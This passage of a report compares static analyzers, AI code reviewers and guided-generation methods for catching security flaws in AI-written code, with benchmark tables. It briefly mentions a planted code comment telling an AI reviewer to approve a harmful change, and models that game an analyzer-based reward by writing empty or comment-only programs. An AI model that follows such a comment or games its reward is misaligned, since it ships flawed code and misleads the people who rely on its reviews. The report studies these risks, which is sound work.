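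All of these items except the tip about prompts would suit human-written code equally well, and that tip is about requesting code rather than reviewing it. Janca has also turned her secure coding guideline into prompts, including one for having a model review code. A search found no test of whether the Cloud Security Alliance's checklist helps reviewers find more flaws.

MITRE has begun to connect its catalogue of weaknesses, the CWE, with coding guides. Version 5.0, released in October 2026, includes a view of the weaknesses that a Python guide from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) addresses. Python reviewers can use it to see which classes of flaw the guide covers and which it leaves out. An earlier release in April added a view of weaknesses related to AI products, but that view covers software that contains AI, whether or not AI wrote the code.

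## New rules and AI reviewers

When a scanner misses flaws in AI-written code, the scanner's developers can write better rules, or a team can have a language model review the code. Researchers have tried both, and several companies now sell security reviews by AI agents. The measured results vary widely, largely because the tests contain different flaws.

### Rules for unfinished code

A model asked for a function may return the function alone, without the other lines a program needs. In this example for the web shop, nothing imports the `yaml` library:

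```python
def load_stock(text):
    return yaml.load(text)
```

`yaml.load` can execute instructions hidden in the text it reads, so it is dangerous when that text comes from a visitor. Cotroneo, De Luca and Liguori (2024) report in *DeVAIC* that CodeQL and Bandit raised no alert on a snippet of this kind, which they attribute to the missing import. A rule that searches the code for `yaml.load` doesn't need the import.

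Meta's Insecure Code Detector also works on such fragments. *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) describes its 189 rules, which cover 50 classes of flaw in eight languages. Some rules are plain text patterns, and others use Semgrep or weggli, a search tool for C and C++. Meta's researchers aimed to cover the ten most relevant patterns in each language. The rules flag risky practices, such as calling a C function that copies text without checking its length, rather than proven vulnerabilities.

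Bhatt and colleagues labeled 50 AI-written answers per language by hand and measured the detector's precision at 96% and its recall at 79%. Their choice of tasks probably raised the recall. They ran the detector on open-source code and asked models to write the flagged passages again, so the detector already had a rule for the flaw that each task was likely to provoke. The high recall that Lunghi and colleagues measured for Bandit and Semgrep on RiskyPy has much the same cause.

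According to *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Meta's CodeShield filter runs the Insecure Code Detector on code as a model produces it, and the first layer of checks takes at most 60 milliseconds. In a later independent test by Shahid and colleagues, CodeShield reported far fewer classes of flaw than CodeQL. Nobody had labeled the flaws in the programs, so the test doesn't show how many CodeShield missed. CodeShield also had only 23 rules for C and C++, the languages tested.

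Cotroneo and colleagues derived the rules for DeVAIC, their tool for Python code, from 240 vulnerable snippets collected from two datasets. They replaced the variable names with neutral ones and compared the snippets within each OWASP category. When two snippets were more than 50% alike, they based a text pattern on the longest sequence the two shared. For example, two snippets with different flaws both read a value from a web request and passed it unchecked to another function. This process produced 85 rules for 35 classes of flaw.

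The researchers then had four AI tools write 500 snippets, and three people labeled each one. The labelers judged 271 of them (54%) vulnerable.

| Tool | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| DeVAIC | 92% | 97% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 72% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 71% | 71% |
| Bandit | 62% | 84% |
| Semgrep | 58% | 91% |
| CodeQL | 39% | 85% |

DeVAIC probably leads because its rules suit the test tasks. SecurityEval, one of the datasets used to develop the rules, also supplied some of the test prompts. DeVAIC's tolerance of incomplete code doesn't explain the lead, because only 65 of the snippets lacked imports and the researchers added the missing lines before running the other analyzers. A search found no independent test of DeVAIC.

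DeVAIC is also too slow for long files. A snippet of 73 tokens (words or parts of words) took 0.12 seconds to scan, and one of 6,892 tokens took 75 seconds. Missing imports also matter less now that agents write whole applications and run them.

Meta's detector and DeVAIC are suited more to the form of AI-written code than to its particular flaws. Their developers started from known insecure patterns rather than a count of the mistakes models make most often.

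### Models that write the rules

Hurlin needed only a few lines to add a new sink to CodeQL, but writing them required knowing the library. A language model could do this for many libraries. In IRIS, for example, a model labels the sources and sinks, and a static analyzer traces the paths between them.

Other systems have the model write the rules themselves. *QLPro* (2025) warns that the quality of these rules depends critically on the source and sink labels the model receives. If the labels omit a sink, the rule misses every path that ends there. Labeling a harmless function as a source can cause false alarms wherever its output goes.

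*QLCoder* (2025) reports a large measured gain. Its AI agent receives the record of a published vulnerability and writes a CodeQL query to detect it. The paper scores the queries by F1, a measure that is high only when both precision and recall are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

QLCoder's queries scored 0.7, compared with 0.073 for CodeQL's standard queries and 0.048 for IRIS. However, QLCoder starts from a description of the flaw it has to find, while CodeQL's standard queries have to work on any program, so the gap doesn't mean QLCoder is ten times better at finding unknown flaws.

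A query made this way can check other programs for the same mistake. That could suit AI-written code, because a model may repeat a mistake across many projects, as DeepSeek did with its logging lines. But someone first has to find and publish an example of the mistake. A search found no test of model-written rules on AI-written code.

### An analyzer and an AI reviewer on the same flaws

A language model can also review code directly, without a rule for each flaw. Early results were poor. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025), two open models reviewed 44 AI-written samples and had a false positive rate of nearly 50%. One model reported a logging flaw in a program that did no logging. Three static analyzers instead missed flaws in 12 to 19 of the samples.

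Current AI reviewers do much better. Snyk VulnBench 2.0, published by Tal and colleagues in October 2026, compares Snyk's static analyzer, Snyk Code, with several AI reviewers on 108 vulnerabilities in 20 web applications. A finding counted only if it named the right class of flaw and pointed to the right place, which for most of the flaws meant within two lines of both the source and the sink.

The table shows the analyzer and the main AI setups. Claude Code ran its built-in security review, and Codex Security is OpenAI's security scanner.

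| Setup | Flaws matched | Findings reported |
|---|---|---|
| Snyk Code | 89 | 425 |
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | 85 | 114 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 5 | 73 | 98 |
| Codex Security with GPT-5.6 Luna | 45 | 216 |
| Codex Security with GPT-5.6 Terra | 35 | 221 |
| Codex Security with GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 | 267 |

Snyk Code and Claude Code with Opus 5 together matched 101 of the 108 flaws, and no other setup in the table matched any of the remaining seven. The gap between the two leaders is small enough to be due to chance.

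Snyk Code found 16 flaws that Opus 5 missed. Six were open redirects, in which a link to a trusted site forwards the visitor to an attacker's address, and three were cross-site scripting. Opus 5 found 12 that Snyk Code missed, seven of them with a path that crossed from one file into another. The 12 included three cases of cross-site scripting, two of SQL injection, two of command injection, and two of mass assignment, in which a request changes a field that the user should not control. They also included the flaw on the web shop's order page, which lets one customer fetch another's record.

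The combined score is high mainly because both tools did well separately. Of the 108 flaws, Snyk Code missed 19 and Opus 5 missed 23. If those misses were unrelated, both tools would have missed about four of the same flaws (19 × 23 / 108). They both missed seven, including one that neither could have matched because of an error in the reference list. This overlap is at least as large as chance would predict, but the numbers are too small to show a real tendency.

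The AI reviewers also found at least seven real flaws missing from both the reference list and Snyk Code's results. Tal and colleagues reproduced all seven in the running applications. Six of the paths pass through third-party code, and four go from the server into the visitor's browser, where an analyzer's trace often ends. After the researchers reported the flaws to Snyk's team, a rule update made one detectable. A scan on October 28 still missed the other six.

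### Why Snyk Code's recall was so high

Snyk Code's 89 matches give it a recall of 82%, far above the 54% and 34% that Firouzi and Ghafari measured for Semgrep and CodeQL on AI-written programs. Snyk's own results vary even more between studies. Its analyzer found none of the 74 flaws in Chaddha and Cao's three AI-written applications and 16.7% of the flaws in Pellew and Raza's human-written applications.

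Every reference flaw in VulnBench is an unprotected path from a source to a sink, the pattern taint analysis searches for. Cross-site scripting, path traversal, command injection and SQL injection make up 61 of the 108 flaws. Only three concern authorization. Snyk Code found none of those three, and Opus 5 found them all.

Snyk Code's recall would change with a different mix of flaws. It matched 89 of the other 105 flaws, or 85%. If missing access checks made up 30% of the flaws and the tool found none of them but still matched 85% of the rest, its recall would fall to about 59%. Broken access control made up 29% of the flaws in Deng and colleagues' audit of 200 vibe-coded applications, though that category also includes flaws that analyzers can trace.

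Tal and colleagues all work for Snyk, and the researchers who reported low scores for Snyk's analyzer sell competing products. Tal's team has published the applications, reference list and results, so others can check them.

Some of the reference flaws already existed in demonstration applications, and the authors planted others with Cursor, an AI coding assistant, so the flaws are also not ordinary mistakes by models. The models that helped plant flaws and the models that later served as reviewers all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the three GPT-5.6 models did both jobs. This could favor the AI reviewers if models recognize their own patterns. But some planting prompts included examples from a Snyk vulnerability database, which could favor Snyk Code. Nobody recorded which flaws came from which model or prompt, so the size of either effect is unknown.

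### What the review instructions left out

Some of Opus 5's misses came from its instructions. Claude Code's built-in review excludes regular-expression denial of service, in which crafted text makes a search pattern run for a very long time. It allows alerts about open redirects and prototype pollution only at extremely high confidence. Prototype pollution is a JavaScript flaw that lets an attacker change properties shared by many objects.

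Tal and colleagues reran Opus 5 with a general audit prompt instead of the built-in review. The table covers the 19 applications on which this run finished.

| Class of flaw | Flaws | Matched with built-in review | Matched with general prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open redirect | 11 | 5 | 9 |
| Prototype pollution | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Regular-expression denial of service | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| All other classes | 85 | 74 | 77 |
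| Total | 105 | 83 | 93 |

The gain was largest where the built-in review had restricted what the model reported. Precision was nearly the same with the general prompt (73.2%) as with the built-in review (74.8%), although such restrictions should reduce false alarms. The general prompt was also cheaper and took about half as long. With it, Opus 5 found more of the 105 flaws than Snyk Code, which found 87. Each AI result comes from a single run, and the runs were about a month apart, so part of the difference between them could be due to chance or a change in the model service.

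Other products lost flaws at different steps. Codex Security with GPT-5.6 Sol reported a location in the right file for 80 flaws but matched only 34, often because it pointed to the start of a function rather than the dangerous line inside it. DeepSec, another AI scanner, first selects files without a model. For 52 of the 108 flaws, it selected none of the files involved, so the model could not find them. A conventional filter can therefore reintroduce the limits that an AI reviewer was supposed to remove.

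Tal and colleagues also cite SecPRBench, a 2026 test on 265 real code changes that introduced a vulnerability. In that test, Codex Security's recall was 8.3 percentage points lower than that of the same model used on its own. A buyer therefore can't tell from the model alone which vulnerabilities a reviewer will fail to report.

### Letting an agent dismiss alerts

A language model can also sort an analyzer's real alerts from false ones. In one test program, a visitor's text goes into a table under one key, and the program then reads a fixed value stored under another key. CodeQL and Semgrep fail to track which value comes out, so they report command injection. An agent that reads those lines can see that the visitor's text never reaches the command.

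Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, tested this approach on the OWASP Benchmark, which has 1,415 vulnerable Java programs and 1,325 sound ones. At least one of four analyzers flagged 98.3% of the sound programs. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4 with the agent framework SWE-agent, dismissed enough of these alerts to cut that share to 6.3%.

The agent also dismissed 314 real flaws, or 22.25% of those it examined. Almost none were injection flaws.

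| Class of flaw | Real flaws dismissed |
|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 0.4% |
| SQL injection | 1.1% |
| OS command injection | 2.4% |
| Cookie without the secure setting | 50.0% |
| Trusted and untrusted data mixed | 77.1% |
| Weak cryptography | 77.2% |
| Weak hashing | 84.5% |

The last four classes account for about 290 of the 314 dismissed flaws. An agent can follow a visitor's input through a program and see whether it reaches a sink. But it needs to know what a hash protects and how strong the method is to judge weak hashing. Xiong and Zhang found that the agent sometimes treated such alerts as advice on good practice, or assumed protections that didn't exist.

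This is a poor fit for vibe-coded applications, in which Deng and colleagues found 112 cryptographic failures. A team could let an agent dismiss injection alerts and have a person handle the rest, but Xiong and Zhang recommend against automatic dismissal in general.

The benchmark also makes the remaining alerts look more reliable than they would be in ordinary code. About half of its programs are flawed, so about 93% of the programs still flagged after filtering would be flawed. If only 5% of programs were flawed and the error rates stayed the same, that share would be 39%.

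Results on newer, real software were better, but the sample was small. Xiong and Zhang tested the agent on 50 CodeQL alerts from five C and C++ projects. It dismissed 21 of the 22 false alarms and only one of the 28 alerts that human raters had judged correct. Its accuracy fell from 96% to 44% when the researchers removed its ability to open other files. When they instead gave the model the same files all at once, it recognized only 36.4% of the false alarms, no more than it did with a simple prompt.

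More exploration doesn't help every model. On the OWASP Benchmark, DeepSeek Chat left 11.2% of the sound programs flagged when it answered a single prompt, but 13.1% when it worked through SWE-agent. In 145 cases, it had the right answer at first and changed it to a wrong one as an agent. It often looked for other problems instead of checking the alert, then kept the alert because of them.

Filtering can't recover a flaw that no analyzer flagged. The recall of the whole process is the analyzer's recall multiplied by the share of flagged real flaws that the filter keeps. An analyzer with 60% recall and a filter that keeps 78% of the real flaws it receives would together find about 47% of all real flaws.

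### Whether a model overlooks its own mistakes

Developers often use the same model, or a closely related one, to write code and review it. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that coding agents will replace human inspection, acknowledges that the writing and reviewing models may share blind spots. A model that tends to write a certain flaw might also fail to notice it, though it might instead recognize its own typical flaws more easily than those of other models.

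*Broken by Default* (2026) tested models by asking each one for a security review of code it had written. Z3, a program that proves logical statements, had already confirmed that the flaws were real. The models recognized 70 of 89 vulnerable programs (78.7%). CodeQL had found none of the flaws in the full set of 90.

So models can often recognize a flaw they have just written, and asking them for a review is worthwhile. But every program in the test was vulnerable, so a model that called all code insecure would have scored 100%. The test also doesn't show that the 19 misses happened because the models had written the code. Those flaws may have been hard for any reviewer to catch.

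A fair test would have two models of similar ability each review both its own flaws and the other's. If each model missed more of its own flaws than the other model did, that would be evidence of a shared blind spot. A search found no such test on known security flaws. VulnBench can't be used for this test because it has no record of which model planted each flaw.

How much a second reviewer adds depends on whether it misses the same flaws as the first. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 21% of the flaws. Together they miss only about 4% (0.21 × 0.21) if their misses are unrelated, but still 21% if they miss the same flaws. *The End of Code Review* proposes several independent agents, possibly based on different models, that must all agree before a change goes through. It also warns that a comment planted in the code could instruct an AI reviewer to approve a harmful change.

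Surikov (2026), in *Securing AI-Generated Code*, tested a system in which one model writes Python, another reviews it, and the first repairs the flaws the reviewer found. Along with the reviewer's findings, the writer receives examples of real vulnerabilities and descriptions of how attackers exploit them. Surikov ran the system with four Claude models as writers, on 26 tasks covering nine classes of flaw, and counted CodeQL and Bandit alerts before and after the repairs.

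The number of alerts fell by 42% on average, and by 57% when the writer also received the scanners' initial alerts. The reviewer helped least with Opus 4.8, whose first drafts had the fewest alerts. Its average fell by 9%, from 0.82 alerts per program to 0.75, while Sonnet 5's fell by 54%. Depending on the model and setup, 15% to 22% of the repairs introduced a new type of alert.

These percentages provide little evidence about blind spots. Surikov called all the models through Anthropic's Claude tool and scored the programs using only CodeQL and Bandit. If the writer and the reviewer both overlooked a missing access check and neither scanner had a rule for it, the program would pass. If the reviewer caught such a flaw, the repair would not improve the score. Surikov also chose classes of flaw that the scanners covered, so the results can't show how much an AI reviewer adds where scanners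 have no rules.

### Time, cost and repeatability

Snyk Code scanned all 20 VulnBench applications in 8 minutes, or 24 seconds each. Based on the published ratios, Claude Code with Opus 5 took about 5.6 hours, or roughly 17 minutes per application, and cost about $165. Snyk Code has no model cost per scan, but the comparison leaves out the license fee that customers pay.

Spending more didn't always improve coverage. Opus 5 matched 81 flaws for about $80 at a lower effort setting, only four fewer than at the higher setting. Codex Security cost 35 times as much with GPT-5.6 Sol as with GPT-5.6 Luna and matched 11 fewer flaws, although much of its low score comes from pointing to the wrong line.

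Somebody also has to read the findings, and Snyk Code reported almost five for each flaw it matched, compared with 1.3 for Opus 5. Most of Snyk Code's extra findings were in classes that VulnBench didn't score, including 195 about hard-coded credentials, and some may be real. Within the scored classes, precision was much closer, at 69% for Snyk Code and 81% for Opus 5. Both figures are minimums because the reference list is incomplete.

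Xiong and Zhang's best agent cost about 15 cents per alert, so checking all 425 of Snyk Code's findings with it would cost about $64. That is less than a full review by Opus 5, but it would find no flaws that Snyk Code missed, and the cost per alert might be higher for large applications. Tal and colleagues suggest testing this combination but haven't done so.

The analyzer has the advantage in repeatability. Snyk Code produced identical findings in three runs, but Tal and colleagues ran each AI setup only once per application, so nobody knows how many of Opus 5's 85 matches would recur. In Surikov's test, an average of 81% of a task's runs ended in its most common verdict, and on average only 8 of the 26 tasks had the same verdict in all ten runs. Some of this variation came from the code-writing AI, which produced new code each time.

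Other evidence suggests that AI reviews vary. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports a 52.2% overlap between the findings of reviewers that use the same model. If two lists are equally long, about 69% of the findings on one also appear on the other. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, AI reviewers found three of the four known WordPress plugin flaws that the free edition of Semgrep had missed, but the highest detection rate was 63%.

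Repeating a review can help. If each run finds a flaw with probability *q*, independently of the others, then *k* runs find it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*.

If *q*, the chance that one run finds a flaw, is 63%, three runs have a 95% chance of finding it at least once. But if the model never recognizes the flaw, *q* is zero and more runs won't find it. Each extra run also costs money and can add false alarms.

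Because analyzers are faster than AI reviews, most teams have reason to run an analyzer on every change and an AI review less often, for instance before a release. An extra AI review makes the most sense for changes to login and permission code, because analyzers have few useful rules there and a missed flaw can expose every customer's data.

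## Making models write code with fewer undetected flaws

Developers can try to make the model write fewer flaws instead of catching them afterwards. *SoK* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of secure code generation, groups the methods by when they act. A developer can put security advice in the prompt, train the model to write secure code, limit the words it can choose while writing, or check a draft and ask for repairs. Many of these methods rely on a static analyzer to find flaws or measure success. A model may then learn to avoid alerts while still writing the flaws that analyzers miss.

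### Interrupting the model at a flagged line

The simplest way to guide a model with an analyzer is to scan a finished program, show the model the alerts, ask for a new version, and repeat until no alerts remain. This can take a lot of computation, because the model may rewrite the whole program each time.

Lunghi and colleagues tested a method called Steering that interrupts the model while it is writing. Suppose the web shop imports its stock list from an XML file. Semgrep flags Python's standard XML parser and suggests a safer replacement:

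```python
from xml.etree import ElementTree     # flagged
from defusedxml import ElementTree    # suggested replacement
```

Steering works in four steps:

1. Semgrep scans the unfinished program after each new line, provided the code so far is syntactically valid.
2. If Semgrep raises an alert, the surrounding software stops the model and deletes the flagged line and everything after it.
3. The software adds the alert to the prompt, along with a recommended fix that another model wrote in advance for that rule.
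4. The model continues from the point before the deleted line.

If the same alert returns, the model starts over from the first line, because an early choice such as an import can lead to the same flaw later. A variant called Comment writes the warning into the code as a comment instead of changing the prompt. Neither method needs access to the model's internals, so both work with commercial models.

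### Gains for one model and losses for others

The table shows the main results for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on RiskyPy, the 73 tasks on which analyzers raise many alerts. FDSP is an older repair method that uses Bandit's alerts, and Self-Refine has the model criticize its own code without an analyzer. A language model judged whether each program worked and was secure.

| Method | Works | Works and is secure | Works and has no alerts | Output tokens |
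|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 96.3% | 52.5% | 10.0% | 1× |
| Steering | 82.2% | 64.4% | 57.1% | 1.7× |
| Comment | 81.3% | 45.7% | 22.4% | 1.9× |
| FDSP | 77.6% | 66.2% | 53.9% | 9.8× |
| Self-Refine | 89.5% | 63.5% | 26.5% | 18.3× |

Steering raised the share of programs that worked and were secure by 11.9 percentage points, or about nine of the 73 tasks. The share that worked but were insecure fell by 26 points, from 43.8% without guidance to 17.8%. Steering also broke many programs, and the share that didn't work rose by about 14 points.

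Self-Refine did almost as well without an analyzer and broke fewer programs, so much of the gain may come from giving the model another pass to address security. Steering used less than a tenth as many tokens as Self-Refine, but it took 9.6 times as long as unguided writing because it scanned the code after every line and restarted the model.

No method significantly increased the share of working, secure programs for either of the other two models, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Qwen2.5-72B, on any of the three benchmarks. On RiskyPy, Steering raised the share of Qwen2.5-72B's programs that the judge considered secure from 42.0% to 56.6%, but the share that worked fell from 82.6% to 62.6%. The share that met both criteria fell from 34.7% to 30.6%.

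The type of repair explains some of the difference. Replacing an XML parser is a small change, and steering helped DeepSeek do it and slightly helped the larger Qwen model. Removing Python's `eval`, which runs text as code, often means reorganizing the surrounding program. Steering solved the problem in 21 of DeepSeek's 33 `eval` cases and broke none of the programs. With the larger Qwen model, it solved 2 of 63 and broke 23. The models differ in age and family as well as size, so the experiment can't show which of these made DeepSeek better at repairs.

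Even DeepSeek made no significant gain on SecEvalPlus, where the analyzers flagged so few of the insecure programs that guidance rarely began. Steering made DeepSeek's results worse on BaxBench.

### Alerts that contradict the task

BaxBench asks for web applications that accept connections from outside, but Semgrep has a rule against the setting that allows this:

```python
app.run(host="0.0.0.0")      # required by the task, but flagged
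app.run(host="127.0.0.1")    # not flagged, but closed to outsiders
```

The prompt told the models to follow a recommendation only if it did not conflict with the task. The models removed the required setting in 79 of the 83 cases where the alert appeared and the unguided version of the application worked.

For DeepSeek, the share of working applications fell from 65.9% to 48.0%. The share that could be exploited also fell, from 32.1% to 22.2%, but this isn't evidence of better security, because an exploit can't reach a server that is closed to outsiders. The share that both worked and were secure fell from 38.9% to 28.6%. A developer might not notice the problem before deployment, because the application still answers requests from the developer's own computer.

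All 83 cases involve the same rule, so 79 of 83 is not a general compliance rate. Another rule flagged web addresses supplied by users, which many of the tasks required. In 53.4% of those cases, DeepSeek's flagged code was still there at the end.

People tend to ignore false alarms, which at least leaves working code unchanged. Lunghi and colleagues recommend removing alerts that conflict with the task before the model sees them. They also suggest making the model respond to each alert by either fixing the code or using the specification to justify keeping it, but they have not tested this.

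### Better scores from the same analyzer

In the same experiment, guided code improved more consistently when graded by the analyzers that guided it than when graded by the judging model. On RiskyPy, Lunghi and colleagues compared four analyzer-guided methods with no guidance on each of the three models. The share of working programs without alerts rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, by 12.3 to 48.4 percentage points. The share of working programs that the judging model rated secure rose significantly in only two, FDSP and Steering with DeepSeek. With Comment, DeepSeek wrote more working programs without alerts but fewer that the judging model rated secure, although the decrease was not significant.

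Guidance may have had a small effect in the other ten comparisons, because a test with only 73 tasks and an imperfect judge could have missed small improvements. Roughly half of the flagged working programs were already secure, according to the judge, so a model could remove their alerts without hiding a flaw or improving security. But in 8.6% to 12.1% of the cases in which Semgrep interrupted a model on RiskyPy, the final program was still insecure even though it worked and no longer triggered the rule.

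Even perfect repairs would make the analyzer a poor grader. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 programs are flawed and an analyzer detects 240 of them. If the model repairs all 240, another scan finds nothing, yet 160 flawed programs remain. In general, with *b* for the base rate and *r* for recall, the share that is still flawed is

*b*(1 − *r*).

The analyzers' recall was 4.2% for DeepSeek on SecEvalPlus, so perfectly repairing every detected flaw would lower the share of insecure programs only from 62.0% to 59.4%. A grader that relied on alerts would then find no flaws in the code.

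### Training on an analyzer's verdict

The same problem can affect training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many programs, each program receives a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, built their own analyzer for 18 classes of flaw and combined its verdict with ordinary tests of whether the program works:

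reward = *α* × *q* + (1 − *α*) × *t*,

where *q* is 1 if the analyzer finds nothing and 0 otherwise, *t* is the share of tests passed, and *α* sets the balance. A program that doesn't run receives −1.

The table shows results for a Qwen2.5-Coder model with 7 billion parameters on 85 database tasks designed to provoke SQL injection.

| Training reward | Works | No alerts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
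| No training | 64.7% | 88.2% | 58.8% |
| Tests only | 87.1% | 5.9% | 3.5% |
| Analyzer only | 63.5% | 100% | 63.5% |
| Tests and analyzer | 85.9% | 100% | 85.9% |

In the second row, rewarding the model only for working code made nearly all of its programs unsafe, according to the analyzer. Rewarding a model only for avoiding alerts can be just as unhelpful. In early experiments by Yao and colleagues, the model learned to write empty programs or only comments. *PurpCode* reports the same behavior, and its training method gives the full reward only when an answer contains code. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) instead discourages programs much longer or shorter than those the model wrote before training. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) subtracts a penalty for Bandit alerts from a reward for passing tests.

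These safeguards stop a model from earning a high score with an empty file, but not from writing a working program whose flaw the analyzer can't detect. The 100% in the table comes from the same analyzer that supplied the reward. That result is fairly believable for SQL injection, because a parameterized query both avoids the alert and fixes the flaw, but that reasoning doesn't extend to every class of flaw. Yao and colleagues also report that training on their analyzer worked better than training on security tests, but they again used the analyzer to measure security.

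In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) used Yao's analyzer as a reward for two Qwen2.5-Coder models and ran the missing check by measuring the results with separate tests of function and security. Both models' rewards kept rising during training, but for the smaller model (3 billion parameters), the share of programs that passed the separate tests eventually fell. A learned reward model, which scores the security of code without running it, had the same problem.

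### Feedback from running the program

Le and colleagues' alternative, FALCON, uses the running program's behavior as evidence. One model writes scripts that attack the program, without specifying the correct result. FALCON runs the scripts and checks for a crash or one of 21 kinds of harmful effect. It discards scripts that cause the harmful effect directly rather than through the program. When FALCON repairs code, it also uses a language model to judge unclear cases.

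The table shows the share of programs that passed the separate tests after training with each reward.

| Reward | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Yao's analyzer | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| Learned reward model | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| Analyzer and learned model | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |

Combining the analyzer with the learned model did not help, but adding FALCON to either one raised the results to 52–57% for the smaller model and 71–77% for the larger one. So analyzer alerts can still be useful in training if another part of the reward checks what the program does.

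Le and colleagues also compared sources of feedback for repairing code without training the model. GPT-5.4-mini worked on 119 tasks from CWEval, a benchmark that tests both function and security, and revised its answers over five rounds. The numbers are changes in percentage points.

| Source of feedback | Programs the source considered secure | Programs that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
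| CodeQL | +5.0 | +6.7 |
| Language model reading the code | +16.0 | 0.0 |
| AI-written tests with expected results | +11.8 | −1.7 |
| FALCON | +33.3 | +25.2 |

CodeQL's alerts led to real improvements here, but on only about eight tasks. The language model that read the code was a worse guide, because it approved more and more programs while results on the hidden tests did not improve overall. Replacing an analyzer with an AI judge therefore doesn't remove the risk of training models or repairing code toward the wrong target.

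These results come from the paper that introduced FALCON, and the training experiment used small models. The gains were much smaller on changes to real software. On 186 tasks from SusVibes, FALCON raised the share of GPT-5.4's solutions that met the security standard from 20.3% to 25.3%. FALCON can only find flaws that its attacks trigger and its checks recognize, so missing access checks remain difficult to detect.

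### Prompts, models and agent set-ups

Most developers can't retrain a model, but they can change what they ask it to do. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng and colleagues tested such changes on 70 flaws from their audit of vibe-coded applications. They restored each project to its state before the flaw and asked an agent for the same feature again. They ran each of eight set-ups three times per flaw, for a total of 1,680 runs, and checked by hand whether the flaw returned.

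The basic set-up used GPT-5.6 Terra and a short prompt like one a user without technical training might write. Each of the other set-ups differed from it in one way.

| Change | Flaw returned |
|---|---|
| None | 25.7% |
| Ask for code that is "ready for production" | 11.0% |
| Add a set of security instructions to the agent | 11.9% |
| Ask for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Ask the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
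| Use the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.2% |
| Use the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.5% |
| Give detailed technical instructions | 45.7% |

Asking for production-ready code, without mentioning security, more than halved the rate. It worked especially well when the missing protection was one that nobody had requested, where the rate fell from 24.2% to 6.1%. The added security instructions reduced the number of runs in which the agent protected one part of an application but not another from four of 30 to one, though these numbers are small. They did not reduce cases in which the agent postponed a task and forgot it.

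The most professional-looking prompt produced the worst result. According to the researchers' reading of the runs, its detailed instructions led the agent to follow the request more literally and use less of its own judgment about security. In the BaxBench experiment, the damage also came from obedience, although the model was following an analyzer. Detailed instructions are risky if the person who writes them doesn't know which protections to include.

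The differences between Terra and Sol, and between no change and a request for self-review, are small enough to be due to chance. The results also cover only the chosen flaws, so an agent that avoided the original flaw but introduced another would count as a success. The 25.7% rate was measured on flaws that agents had already produced once, so it is a poor guide to how often they produce flaws in general.

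Patir and colleagues compared several approaches by testing whether the code worked and whether it was secure. The table shows the share of programs that passed both kinds of test on CWEval's small tasks and BaxBench's web applications.

| Model and approach | CWEval | BaxBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, no change | 41.2% | 3.8% |
| Security prompt | 42.9% | 5.1% |
| Self-critique | 37.0% | 7.4% |
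| SafeCoder, trained on secure code | 40.3% | 8.4% |
| PurpCode's trained model | 30.3% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, no change | 60.5% | 34.2% |
| Security prompt | 72.3% | 38.3% |
| Self-critique | 57.1% | 30.6% |
| Agent with files and a command line | 91.6% | 41.8% |

The agent did best, even though it received no security feedback. It could build and run its code, so more of its programs worked, and on CWEval a much larger share of the working programs were also secure. Self-critique made working programs more secure but broke others. In one case, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini switched to a stronger encryption method whose output the rest of the system could not decrypt. A model can therefore break a program by making it more secure, even without feedback from an analyzer.

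The models in Patir's comparison scored at least 86% on average on questions about secure coding but often failed to apply the rules when writing code, so lack of knowledge was not the main obstacle. Deng and colleagues propose preventing an agent from finishing a task while a risk it has recognized remains unresolved. They also recommend having the agent's software enforce common unstated requirements, such as permission checks on the server. They have not tested either measure.

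### Four hundred applications with and without a security paragraph

Andročec (2026) tested a more explicit prompt in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*. Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, each built 100 web applications twice, once from a prompt that only described the application and once from the same prompt with an added paragraph requiring specific protections, including parameterized queries, password hashing, secure cookies and access control. Several static analyzers, web scanners and dependency scanners then examined all 400 applications.

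| Measure | Without paragraph | With paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Findings per application | 20.1 | 13.5 |
| High-severity findings in the applications' own code | 103 | 54 |
| High-severity warnings about packages | 198 | 344 |
| Packages declared per application | 3.1 | 6.4 |

The paragraph reduced reported findings by about a third, with similar results for both agents. These findings are tool reports, not confirmed vulnerabilities. Most of the improvement was in problems a web scanner can detect from outside, such as missing headers and cookie settings. The paragraph also included an instruction to let users act only on their own data, but the experiment can't show whether this reduced missing access checks, because it relied on conventional tools.

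The agents often met the new requirements by installing packages, which doubled the number of packages declared and brought in more known vulnerabilities, though high-severity warnings per package did not rise. Some of the packages were unnecessary. Among 38 pairs of applications whose descriptions mentioned no users or accounts, 36 of the versions with the paragraph included a login or session package, compared with 17 of those without it.

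Which packages an agent chooses may matter more than how many. In the JavaScript applications built with the paragraph, nearly all the extra warnings came from three packages and their dependencies. Twelve applications that used only alternatives to these packages had no high-severity warnings, while 67 that used at least one of the three averaged 5.1. Andročec made this comparison after seeing the data, and the agents chose the packages themselves, so the result doesn't prove that prompts naming suitable packages work, but it is a reason to test them.

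### A proposal to store expert feedback

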